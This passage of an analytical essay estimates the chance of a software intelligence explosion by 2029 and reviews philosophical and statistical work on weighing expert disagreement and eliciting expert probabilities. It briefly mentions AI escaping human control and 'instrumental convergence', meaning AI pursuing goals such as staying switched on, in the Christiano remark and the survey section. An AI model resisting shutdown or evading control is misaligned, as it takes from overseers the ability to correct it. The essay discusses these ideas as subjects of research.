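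**Automated research.** In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel makes a strong case for the first step. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of how quickly AI has mastered well-defined problems in mathematics. Mathematicians also value new concepts, which AI has so far shown little ability to invent. But AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works best, which they can learn by trying many combinations of existing ideas. Patel therefore expects AI's strengths to matter even more in AI research than in mathematics.

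He also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top 10% of researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence because it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it. Anthropic's is more relevant, but the last tasks to be automated will probably be the hardest.

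The best evidence for a low credence comes from Kapoor and colleagues. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and most tests of progress towards automated research use tasks that are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

Agents might well fail such a test in 2026 even if they are going to automate research by 2029. Suppose the chance of failing now is 80% if they will and 97% if they won't. Failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely if they won't, which lowers the probability of the first step from 60% to 55%. Lowering it to 22% would take evidence that is about 5 times as likely if they won't. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, and a year or two of new models without any progress might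 be strong enough evidence.

Everyday experience with AI is even weaker evidence against a fast takeoff. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel agrees that current models can't take over all white-collar work, and has long argued that their weak learning abilities make them less productive. These limits support doubts about rapid social change, but most jobs aren't much like machine learning research.

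**Acceleration.** For the second step, the doubter's best argument is that research will run short of computing power for experiments. METR's findings at Anthropic make the tightest versions of this bottleneck unlikely, but are quite consistent with a looser one that still prevents runaway progress. On a view like Naam's, the chance of this much acceleration might be 10%. Someone who gives equal weight to that figure and the original 50% would end up at 30%. To go down to 22%, they should want more direct evidence, such as an experiment in which research teams with extra AI labour but no extra chips soon stop making faster progress.

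The chance of this step also depends on the chosen speed-up, but a doubter who chose a larger one would not lower the total much. Davidson and Houlden give only about 20% to ten years of progress within one year. That much progress would make superintelligence more likely, perhaps 80%, so the total would be 60% × 20% × 80%, or about 10%, compared with 15%.

AI might speed up its own development without becoming superintelligent, since it could still be worse than people at many things. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car or an AI travel agent has to learn from its failures under real conditions. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

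Kokotajlo replies that faster research will remove limitations such as AI's need for so much data. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to compete with or control. Both replies are about systems nobody has built, so 50% seems a fair place to start. To justify 22%, a doubter would want to see several generations of models get much better at research without learning much faster from experience in other fields.

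Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, it will be some evidence that AI can learn outside mathematics and code. But success in games is clearly defined, so it will be little evidence about work where success is hard to define.

### What if the model is wrong?

A doubter who gives each of the three steps 22% has probably estimated the later steps without imagining that the earlier ones had really happened, a mistake Yudkowsky warned about. Someone who gave automated research only 22% and then saw it happen would have to conclude that AI was better than they had thought. They might then raise the other two steps to 40% each, which would make the overall credence 3.5%.

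The steps might also leave out other routes to a fast takeoff. For example, AI could do 90% of the research work almost instantly while people did the rest at their old pace. If computing power weren't a constraint, research would then go ten times faster, even though AI hadn't automated all of it.

Suppose the doubter still arrives at 1%, but admits a 10% chance that this way of dividing up the problem is badly wrong. If it is, they have no good reason to reject something like the original 15%. Their overall credence should then be 90% × 1% + 10% × 15%, or 2.4%. With a 20% chance of error, it would be 3.8%. Even if their model gave the hypothesis no chance, they could stay at 1% only by being at least 93% sure of the model, and few models of AI progress justify that much confidence.

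### The same questions for believers

To give a fast takeoff a 50% chance, someone has to give its three steps an average probability of about 79%. A 90% chance requires an average of about 97%. A high probability on the first step now has a fair amount of evidence behind it, at least for people who trust METR's report and the trends at Anthropic. A high probability on the second is harder to support. Kokotajlo says only that progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot once AI has automated research, and he acknowledges some uncertainty. If we use Davidson and Houlden's 60% for the second step, the other two have to average 91% for the product to reach 50%.

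Believers should also allow for mistakes in their models. If someone's model gives 60%, but there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, in which case they would say 15%, their credence should be 51%. The AI Futures Project's model badly underestimated the acceleration that METR reported, and underestimating progress doesn't make the model more reliable. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the recent updates but worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

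Confident believers in an early takeoff have an advantage over doubters because their forecasts will soon be tested. Suppose a believer gives a 55% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, with 35% for 2027 and 20% for 2028. If 2027 passes without one, the credence should fall to 20/65, or 31%. The believer would need other evidence to justify staying at 55%, such as a deliberate slowdown by the companies.

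It helps to say in advance what would count as a failed forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A 2027 without a takeoff would not have been very surprising under that forecast, but it would count heavily against the one their group made in November. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if no AI was close to being able to automate AI research by the end of 2028, provided nobody had deliberately slowed down.

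### Which low credences can the evidence support?

A credence of about 5% to 20% in superintelligence through a software explosion by the end of 2029 seems defensible. Someone can reach about 5% by multiplying 50% for automated research, 30% for acceleration given automated research, and 35% for superintelligence given both. Some evidence supports each of those doubts, but someone at 5% should expect to revise the number often.

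A credence of 1 or 2% in the same event looks too low. To justify it, a doubter would need either evidence against every step, which nobody has yet produced, or a nearly decisive argument against one of them. In either case, the chance that the doubter's reasoning is mistaken would also have to be unusually small. For a credence of 0.02%, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 750, assuming again that the doubter would otherwise say 15%, and no argument about the future of AI research is that reliable.

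Very low credences are easier to defend for narrower claims. If a sceptic divides a 15% credence evenly over three years, 2027 gets 5%, and it should probably get less than the later years because AI has to automate research first. So 2% for 2027 alone is reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks it is a clear mistake not to give superintelligence in 2027 an "importantly non-zero chance", but 2% might qualify for an event this consequential.

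The probability also falls if the hypothesis includes rapid social change. Someone who accepts the 15% but agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions change slowly might see only a 10% chance that superintelligence would transform everyday life within a year or two. They could then give the whole sequence a probability of 1.5% without disputing much of what believers say about AI itself.

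Removing the deadline has the opposite effect. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so timing may account for much of a sceptic's doubt about the next three years. If AI is 95% likely to automate AI research eventually and the other two steps stay at 50%, the chance of a fast takeoff at some point is 24%. A sceptic who gives it 2% with no deadline would have to put both remaining steps at about 15%, and evidence that AI is still bad at research in 2026 wouldn't support either estimate.

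## How far should the disagreement of other experts move a credence?

Erdil and Kokotajlo have heard each other's reasons and still disagree about how likely a software intelligence explosion is, though both give it far more than 2%. Someone who gives it 2% might have an answer to every argument they make. But two well-informed people think 2% is too low, and that could itself be evidence that it is. Philosophers disagree about how much such evidence should count.

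### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts with an easy case. You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes highly confident that it's $45. You have both done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other.

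Christensen thinks you should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. Your friend is an epistemic peer, meaning she is about as well informed and reliable on the question as you are, so you have no more reason to suspect her arithmetic than your own. Likewise, if two meteorologists with equally good records have studied the same data, and one gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%, each should move towards the other's estimate.

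Christensen objects to simply calling both numbers reasonable, though doing so may seem more open-minded. He describes two doctors who have examined the same patient. One has a credence of 65% in theory A, which is simpler, while the other has 65% in theory B, which fits the data slightly better. The treatment for A is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's 35% credence in A just as well as 65%.

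In 2007 Christensen took cases like this to suggest that any body of evidence has only one fully rational response. He has since told the philosophy site 3:16 that he now considers this largely separate from the question of how to respond to disagreement. The doctor has a problem whether or not there is only one such response. The patient needs the theory that is more likely to be true, and two people can both reason acceptably without being equally likely to be right.

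### Equal weight, steadfastness and total evidence

Christensen's verdict fits what Elga named the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's judgment as much weight as your own. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives a simple argument for it. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their reasons about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers, so he has no reason to favour either person and should say 0.6. If this happened with 10,000 trees, Oliver would be more accurate by splitting the difference than by siding with either person. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should adopt 0.6 as well.

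The main worry about this view is that it leads to scepticism. Peter van Inwagen points out that almost every philosophical thesis has opponents as well qualified as its defenders, so a philosopher who gave those opponents equal weight could hardly believe anything in philosophy. The same problem arises in history. People who study history have views on whether Truman dropped the atomic bomb on Japan partly to intimidate the Soviet Union, and like Kelly (2006), they ordinarily consider their views on such questions rational.

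Defenders of the "steadfast view" hold that you can often keep your credence when a peer disagrees. Richard Foley argues that you can't reason at all without trusting your own faculties, and that this trust gives you some reason to trust other people, who have similar faculties. But if someone's answer looks wrong to you, Foley thinks you have grounds to consider them unreliable on this question. Van Inwagen suggests that you may also have an insight you can't put into words. Your friend at the restaurant can say all of this about you, though, and an amateur could use Foley's reasoning to dismiss a whole profession.

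Some disagreements justify keeping your credence unchanged. If your friend had said that each share was $450, more than the entire bill, you should think she had made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of peer. Suppose you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the climate is warming. Before learning her view, you also think that if she denies it, there is a 95% chance that you are right and she is wrong. Taylor is your "likelihood peer" but not your "conditional peer". Danny and Janice, two students who often compare their mathematics homework, are peers in both senses. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%.

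A doubter can apply this distinction before hearing what a well-informed researcher thinks of fast takeoff, by asking who would probably be closer to the truth if the researcher said 50%. A doubter who expects to be right 95% of the time has to explain why, and it would be hard to find grounds as good as those for believing in climate change for a forecast this uncertain.

Thomas Kelly proposed a compromise called the "total evidence view", which holds that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what your peers think of it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If rationality required only splitting the difference, 80% would become a reasonable credence as soon as they told each other their credences, even though nothing they had learned supported it. On Kelly's view, 80% would still be far too high.

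A defender of equal weight can reply that a good response to new information doesn't make up for an earlier mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, although he has five pets and an old house. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That is the right inference from what he believed, but his new belief is still irrational. Likewise, the peers at 70% and 90% may be responding correctly to their disagreement when they both move to 80%, even if their earlier mistakes make any credence near 80% irrational.

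Kelly's view is hard to use, because people who have misjudged the evidence think they have judged it correctly. If Erdil and Kokotajlo both tried to follow it, each could conclude that the evidence supported his own credence and that the other should change his more. But the view explains why nobody can justify a credence just by finding peers who share it.

### Does equal weight undermine itself?

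According to Lewis, most philosophers who write about disagreement reject strong versions of the equal weight view. Suppose you are 90% sure that the view is true, and equally good philosophers have an average credence of 30% in it. If you follow the view, you should give up most of your confidence in it. But once you think it is probably false, you lose your reason for deferring to those philosophers.

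Lewis offers two defences and admits that neither is complete. The first is that the opponents may only be saying that people are entitled to stand firm, not that standing firm makes them more accurate. The second is to exempt the rule from itself, so that you defer to your peers about everything except whether to defer. In *Are Conciliatory Views of Disagreement Self-Defeating?*, Matheson (2015) also modifies how we should understand conciliatory views, then defends them against several versions of the charge that they are self-defeating.

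Milder views have the same problem, since anyone who gives peers *some* weight has to decide how much to give peers who disagree about how much weight peers deserve. A completely steadfast person avoids this problem, but only by ignoring obvious evidence. In Lewis's example, you think the bin collection is on Thursday, then see on Tuesday that all your neighbours have put their bins out. You should at least wonder whether you have the wrong day.

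The charge is a good reason not to be certain that the equal weight view holds in every case. It is a much weaker objection to Christensen's verdict about the restaurant, because you can reach that verdict from the two track records without any general theory of disagreement.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't agree to disagree if they are rational Bayesians with the same prior, and if their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior and that the other is rational, knows that the other knows the same about them, and so on without end. Under these conditions their posteriors must be identical, even if they have seen different evidence.

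Suppose two flatmates both think there is a 50% chance that a shop is open. One walks past and sees a light on, which is four times as likely if the shop is open as if it is closed, and moves to 80%. The other phones and gets no answer, which is two-thirds as likely if the shop is open, and moves to 40%. They tell each other only these percentages. Because they have the same prior and trust each other's reasoning, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds that the shop is open are 4 × 2/3, or 8 to 3, and both flatmates move to 73%.

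The midpoint, 60%, is the wrong answer in this case because each flatmate has evidence the other lacks. Adam and Beatrice, however, have already shared everything they know, so neither learns anything new about the tree from the other's credence.

If the second flatmate had started at 10% instead of 50%, the first would end up at 73% and the second at 23%, even if they told each other everything. Disputes about fast takeoff are often like this. Williams starts from the thought that crazy things rarely happen, while others start from trends in what AI can do. The theorem gives neither side any reason to adopt the other's starting point.

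The other conditions fail too. Bostrom and colleagues note that it is hard to make people's honest credences common knowledge. A forecaster may exaggerate to get attention or give a lower number to look sensible, and nobody can be sure that everyone else has reasoned flawlessly.

When Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff years ago, one of the issues was how imperfect reasoners should respond to disagreement. According to the Alignment Forum's *Modest Epistemology*, both accepted that perfectly rational people would converge. Hanson thinks that irrational people still benefit from moving towards each other, whereas Yudkowsky sees little reason to move towards someone who is being irrational. One of Hanson's arguments is that if your upbringing gave you a different prior from mine, you should keep it only if you have some reason to think your upbringing was a better guide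 to the truth.

### Who is a peer on something that has never happened?

In the restaurant case, a long record of past bills shows that your friend is a peer. No one has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions. The closest substitute is people's record of forecasting AI benchmarks, which may be a poor guide to who is right about takeoff.

If the experts have no track record, you have to compare them on other things that make them likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, bias, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Two people are rarely equal on all of these, and it is often unclear how to weigh one against another. For example, an economist may understand bottlenecks better than an AI researcher but know far less about how companies train their models.

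It can also be unclear which field a question belongs to. In Lewis's example, someone in the early 1940s wants to know whether there will soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than any that exist. Experts on explosives would have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Similarly, astronomers and rocket scientists once agreed about how much acceleration a spacecraft needed, but astronomers weren't experts on whether anyone could build an engine to produce it.

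Lewis suggests working out for yourself how the parts of a question fit together, then deferring to the relevant experts on each part. For fast takeoff, you could ask AI researchers when AI will be able to do their jobs, and economists how much a shortage of computing power would slow the takeoff. This makes better use of what each group knows, but the answer then depends on how you divide up the question.

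Elga has a different reply to the threat of scepticism. He argues that people who disagree about the main question in a complicated subject usually disagree about many related ones too, so they may not regard each other as peers. A doubter might think a believer is wrong about bottlenecks, data and the meaning of METR's report, and conclude that the believer has poor judgment. That conclusion is sometimes fair, but if the doubter reaches it through the same reasoning that the believer disputes, the doubter is treating the disagreement itself as evidence of poor judgment.

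### How many experts is a hundred experts?

Agreement among experts is much more convincing if they make their mistakes independently. If 100 people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their errors are independent and centred on the right answer, the average guess is typically off by about a tenth as much as one person's. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem also depends on uncorrelated errors, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. But 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes that people don't always form their opinions independently, which makes it hard to know how much the number of people on each side matters.

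The advantage of averaging many experts shrinks quickly as their errors become more correlated. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *c*, averaging *n* experts is only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) experts with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | What 10 experts are worth | What 100 experts are worth | Limit for any number of experts |
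|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

People who forecast AI read the same reports, use the same few models and often know each other, so their errors could easily have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, a hundred forecasters who all gave fast takeoff a 50% chance should count for about as much as two independent ones. The same is true of a hundred economists who all doubt fast takeoff because they learned the same model of growth.

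### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Lewis defends a very strong form of what he calls "epistemic modesty". He thinks that in nearly all cases the credences of your peers and superiors should dominate your own, and your convictions should count for no more than those of one other peer. His rule of thumb is to find the group of experts best placed to answer the question and believe whatever they agree on. If they don't agree, he thinks you shouldn't be confident of any answer.

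Critics often object that experts are biased or have a poor record. Lewis asks how the critics are any better. Ideology may distort professional economics, for example, but it distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. If you think you have evidence that the experts lack, you can show it to them and see whether they change their minds. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong, and found that their bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still fail more than half the time.

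Modesty doesn't rule out very low credences. Lewis gives cold fusion a 1 in 100,000 chance and extrasensory perception 1 in a million, because scientists overwhelmingly reject both. He can't get these numbers just by averaging everyone's credences. If even one in 1,000 equally good judges gave extrasensory perception a 50% chance, the average would be at least 0.05%, or 500 times his figure. He also has to judge that the believers reason less well and have a bad track record. No comparable consensus exists against fast takeoff, so a doubter can't justify a credence that low by deferring to experts.

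In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that modesty makes people throw away evidence about themselves. Dreamers usually think they are awake. If that were all you could take into account, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep right now at about one in three. But you can tell that you're awake, even though a dreamer would say the same. In Yudkowsky's view, someone who has studied common errors in reasoning and practised avoiding them can similarly expect to do better than average, even though a crackpot could make the same claim.

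The modest person also has to decide whom to defer to. Most people believe in God, but when Yudkowsky asked one defender of modesty why he didn't, he answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky thinks that if you can trust your own judgment about God, you can trust it elsewhere. He still defers to people who have earned it. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people about sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a class and see what happened. The script failed badly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

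The argument about dreaming is a good objection to a rule that forbids you to use what sets you apart from other people. Lewis doesn't defend such a rule, because when he asks how you are better, he invites you to give that kind of evidence. The two sides disagree instead about how often people who think they have a good answer are right.

Yudkowsky used the Bank of Japan as one of his main examples to try to show that he could tell when experts were wrong. Relying on economics bloggers, he had concluded that the bank's tight monetary policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars. In 2013, the bank changed course and set out to print much more money. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%.

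Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Apart from the global recession, Japan's economy hadn't been shrinking before 2013, and Barnett could see no significant change in its growth afterwards. The Bank of Japan also didn't reach the sustained inflation it was aiming for until at least 2022. Barnett doesn't think it was wrong to print money, so the bloggers may have been right. But the example no longer shows that Yudkowsky could beat the experts, and Yudkowsky had counted it as a success without noticing the problem.

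This supports Lewis's suspicion of people who trust their own judgment over the experts'. But experts are so divided on fast takeoff that Lewis's rule gives little guidance there beyond not being confident, which counts against a credence of 2% as well as one of 90%.

### Two credences instead of one

If everyone deferred to everyone else, nobody would discover anything new. People would also count the same opinions more than once. Suppose Adam's own view is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, but Beatrice has split the difference and now says 0.6. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, averages it with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.6 and gets 0.6. He should have averaged the three people's own views, which gives 0.53, because Beatrice's 0.6 already included Adam's opinion.

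Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. Your independent impression is what you would believe from the arguments alone, and your all-things-considered credence also takes other people's views into account. Beatrice can then report an impression of 0.4 and act on an all-things-considered credence of 0.6. Lewis thinks the impression is usually more helpful to publish, since other people can combine it with their own. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* says they rarely see anyone make this distinction outside that community and its neighbours, and partly blames its absence for both excessive modesty and the overconfident backlash against it.

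The economist Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky relied on, works in a similar way. He develops his views on macroeconomics independently of the consensus because he thinks that is how the profession makes progress. But he says that an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

The distinction matters most for very low credences. Suppose a doubter's impression of fast takeoff is 2%, and she gives a tenth of the weight to Kokotajlo's view, which she treats as 50%. A weighted average puts her all-things-considered credence at about 7%, although some other ways of combining probabilities would move her less. To stay at 3% or below, she could give Kokotajlo no more than about 2% of the weight. By the same method, a believer at 50% who gave equal weight to a sceptic at 15% would come down to about 33%.

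A low credence stated in public is therefore ambiguous. A sceptic who says 2% may be reporting their own impression, which can be reasonable, or may be claiming that 2% is still right after accounting for the views of everyone who disagrees.

### But have they engaged with the arguments?

Believers in a surprising claim often say that the sceptics haven't studied the case for it, and that most people who do study it are convinced. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why this can happen even if the claim is false (Noosphere89, 2025, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*).

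People hear a first round of arguments and decide whether the subject deserves more of their time. How compelling the arguments seem to someone depends on how good they are, plus some random error. People who aren't impressed leave, and the rest hear a second round that answers their objections, then a third. After a few rounds, most of those still listening believe the claim, because almost everyone likely to reject it has left.

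Suppose 1,000 people start studying a case made in five rounds of argument. Each round convinces 70% of those who hear it, and the rest leave. Only 240 people hear the fifth round, and 168 of them accept it. So 70% of those who studied the whole case believe the claim, compared with 17% of those who started. If people reject the claim whenever they find a round unconvincing, only 168 would believe it even if all 1,000 heard the whole case.

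The believers will also feel very secure. Each sceptic left over a step that most people who heard it found convincing. Every objection therefore looks weak to the people who know the reply to it, even though 83% of the original audience rejected one of the steps.

The people who left are important evidence. Suppose each round convinces 80% of its audience if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. Among the people who heard every round, 80% would believe the claim if it were true and 70% if it were false, a difference that would be easy to miss. Among everyone who started, the shares would be 33% and 17%. Counting only the experts who have engaged with the arguments throws away most of this information.

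This kind of selection probably affected the 2022 tournament, where the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. That doesn't show the experts were wrong, because a sound argument would also attract believers. Selection can favour scepticism too. Economists who find talk of superintelligence silly may never learn enough about AI to change their minds, and may then cite each other's lack of interest as evidence.

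Raemon, who commented on Noosphere89's post, took several years to accept that AI is a serious risk, partly because clever people can argue for almost anything. Reading the critics, including Hanson, helped, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Such poor criticism is some evidence that the risk is serious, but Trammell's account predicts a good deal of it either way, because people who leave after the first round will write poor criticisms of the fourth. It would be stronger evidence if critics who had heard every round still had no good objections.

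It is reasonable to give less weight to experts who haven't studied an argument, especially if it contains a fact they don't know. They should still get some weight, because they know their own field and have usually heard enough to form an impression. The discount should also apply to both sides, including believers who have never looked closely at the evidence for bottlenecks.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

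*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured how familiar AI experts are with the arguments about catastrophic risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field also attended.

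Many of them didn't know the basic vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. It means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it at all. And 58% were unfamiliar with the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

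Respondents who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

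Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But people may read about the risk because they already find it plausible, as in Trammell's account. The few safety researchers alone could also produce much of the correlation between familiarity and scepticism. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.6 for agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry. If they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, they would create a correlation of about −0.24 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

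The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three of the readings were warnings about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Random assignment avoids Trammell's problem because the respondents didn't choose what to read. The readings had no clear effect, but only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for studying the arguments.

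The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from not knowing how AI works, but that argument would be about as weak as the one it mirrors. To find out whether studying the arguments changes experts' minds, researchers would have to choose experts at random, pay them to work through the best case for each side, and record the credences of everyone who started, including those who gave up.

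## How are the judgments of disagreeing experts combined and reported?

Even if researchers picked experts at random and paid them to study both sides, the experts' credences would probably still vary widely. Suppose a government committee asks two of these experts how likely a fast takeoff is, and one says 0.1% while the other says 20%. The committee can question them more carefully, combine their numbers into one, or report the disagreement.

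### Questioning the experts

The form of a question can change the answer, especially when the probability is small. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes exercises with people on training courses. Some gave a journey time to Heathrow Airport that they were 95% confident of beating, and others gave one that they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, as if a 5% chance of being late were the same as hardly any chance. In another exercise, people gave a 7.7% chance to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next Summer Olympics. When the form split this outcome into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two probabilities added up to 10.4%. The samples were small, but both effects are a concern for anyone who asks experts for a probability near 1%.

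An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for questioning experts, designed to limit such problems. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire without seeing each other's answers. The organizers send everyone the average and the spread of the answers, and the experts can then revise their own. Anyone who is still far from the rest usually has to give a reason. After several rounds, the organizers typically average the final answers. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* that Delphi groups have been more accurate than individual forecasters. The main criticism is that experts feel pressure to move towards the group after the first round. An expert who estimates 20% and sees an average of 2% may lower their estimate even though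 nobody has answered their argument.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a two-round version of Delphi with more discussion. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains it to doctors who are planning trials for rare diseases. Each of 10 to 20 experts privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, then says how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and asks why they differ. The experts answer again in private, with no requirement to agree, and an analyst averages the second set of answers. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used the protocol with 33 participants to assess issues involving AI and the military, and by design didn't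 seek a consensus.

The Sheffield protocol seeks a consensus among the experts. O'Hagan used it in July 2014 with five experts, who spent a day estimating how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the evidence. Each expert then wrote down a plausible range and tested it by imagining a report that the true value was just outside it. If they could believe the report, the range was too narrow. Next they gave a median, which the true value was equally likely to be above or below, and split each half into two equally likely parts. The facilitator revealed the answers and started the discussion only after everyone had finished these steps.

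In the final round, the group agrees on one probability distribution. According to *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, the experts should judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the whole discussion, rather than average their views or compromise. This lets a group produce an answer even when its members disagree widely. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of elbow surgery, the experts' individual answers differed too much for the researchers to average, so the experts met and settled on one distribution.

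O'Hagan asks whose probability a group's agreed answer is, since the members may have compromised without believing it. He also advises against inviting people whose opinions are too firmly held, and suggests that such people send their views in writing. That makes sense for a workshop on illness in old age, but on fast takeoff it could leave out the people who have thought about the question most, and the remaining experts would find it easier to agree.

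Nobody knows which protocol is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and compare their judgments on many questions whose answers later became known.

### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses no discussion among the experts and gives more weight to those who do well on a test. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the organizers know the answers or soon will. For each question, the experts give a median and a 90% range, leaving a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

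With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The score is about 62% for an expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2, and about 0.014% for an overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5.

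The second score measures how informative the expert is, and narrower ranges score higher. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the two experts above were equally informative, the first would get about 4,500 times as much weight as the second. In the full version of the model, experts below a cutoff for calibration get no weight. The analyst picks the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions.

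*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. The comparison favoured Cooke's model because it used the model's own scores and the same test questions that had set the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran a fairer test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, using 49 newer studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, because their narrower ranges more than made up for slightly worse calibration. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the experts in each study, and found that the experts differed in quality by more than luck could explain.

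A weighted combination of the experts' distributions reportedly improved single-number predictions by 65% over the usual method, which is to average the experts' best guesses. This means the usual method's errors were 1.65 times as large, so the weighted method cut the error by 39%. The usual method's errors were already 1.46 times as large as those from combining the whole distributions with equal weights, so the weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

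Most of the gain in accuracy came from asking experts how uncertain they were. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' full probability distributions, the median was close to 200, even with every expert weighted equally.

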